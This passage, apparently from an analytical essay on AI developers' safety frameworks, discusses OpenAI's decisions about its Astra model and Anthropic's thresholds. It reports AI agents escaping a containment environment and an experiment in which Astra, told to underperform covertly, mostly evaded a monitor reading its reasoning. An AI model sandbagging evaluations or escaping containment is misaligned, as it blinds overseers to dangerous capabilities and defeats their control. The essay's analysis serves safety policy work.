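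OpenAI also had options between a full halt and carrying on as before. Suppose that continuing under strict controls would cost 4 and avert 900 of the 1,000 units of harm, while a halt would cost 20 and avert all of it. Moving from controls to a halt costs another 16 and averts another 100, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is Critical is above 16/116, or about 14%. If that chance is 10%, the company should impose the controls and keep working. If the controls would avert only 500, the cut-off for a halt falls to 16/516, or about 3%, and the company should halt at the same 10% chance.

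The case for what OpenAI did in August thus depends heavily on how well its controls worked. The July incident was a bad sign, because agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI replied that, according to retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring about customers' use of the model, but less so about research, because those safeguards were not protecting the research systems involved. By mid-August, the company had rebuilt much of its research environment but was still moving workloads to it.

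A halt in cybersecurity need not last long. OpenAI settled Astra's status in 25 days, so a rule that stopped development until the tests were in would have delayed it by less than a month. The laboratory trial of the 2025 models, by contrast, took most of a year to reach publication and left their status open. The argument for a strict halt rule is stronger where testing is quick than where it is slow, but OpenAI's framework has the same rule for both.

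Astra is nevertheless the first case here in which uncertainty delayed a model. The 2025 safeguards were ready in time, but in August 2026 OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it built the missing protections.

### When the next level cannot be ruled out

Treating a model as over one threshold is safe only if the model is below the next one, so Anthropic had to rule out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4. Likewise, OpenAI's safeguards for High capability are not enough for a model with Critical capability. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out High capability to being unable to rule out Critical capability in six months.

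Ruling out the Critical level became easier again once OpenAI had a confirmed Critical model for comparison. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it treated as High but found to be below Critical. On the test built from recent flaws, GPT-6 Sol reached 5.5%, far below Astra's 31.5%, and Luna solved nothing. OpenAI's argument is weaker where it also relies on GPT-6 Sol being about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, because several critics had argued after the Hugging Face attack that GPT-5.6 Sol was itself Critical.

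The problem could arise next in biology. In one passage of the Astra system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that the model reached High in biology. In another, it wrote that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High and that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The second wording fits the evidence better, because two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded OpenAI's preset levels may be saturated.

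OpenAI ruled out Critical in biology using four tests of biological prediction, all of which Astra failed. Astra came closest when predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI called its thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. These are reasonable first attempts, but a modest improvement in the next model, or a small change in the thresholds, could leave OpenAI unable to rule out Critical in biology too.

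Low scores are also becoming harder to trust. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform covertly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The result shows that Astra can do this when told to, not that it tends to. This ability matters mainly when developers use low scores to rule out a dangerous capability. Astra could not have faked a working browser exploit, but it could in principle have deliberately made a poor prediction about a virus.

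Anthropic had faced a similar problem with its threshold for AI research, which in 2025 it defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Unlike in its reasoning about weapons, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though this was becoming harder to judge. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report, which covered much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. That kind of caution was easy to accept because a report is far less disruptive than a halt.

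OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so every more capable successor to Astra will carry the same cybersecurity label. The company has begun to rely on other checks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and trains frontier models without live internet access. It was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra at the time, explaining that it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The reviews apply whether or not a model has crossed a new threshold, but OpenAI still decides when a model has passed.
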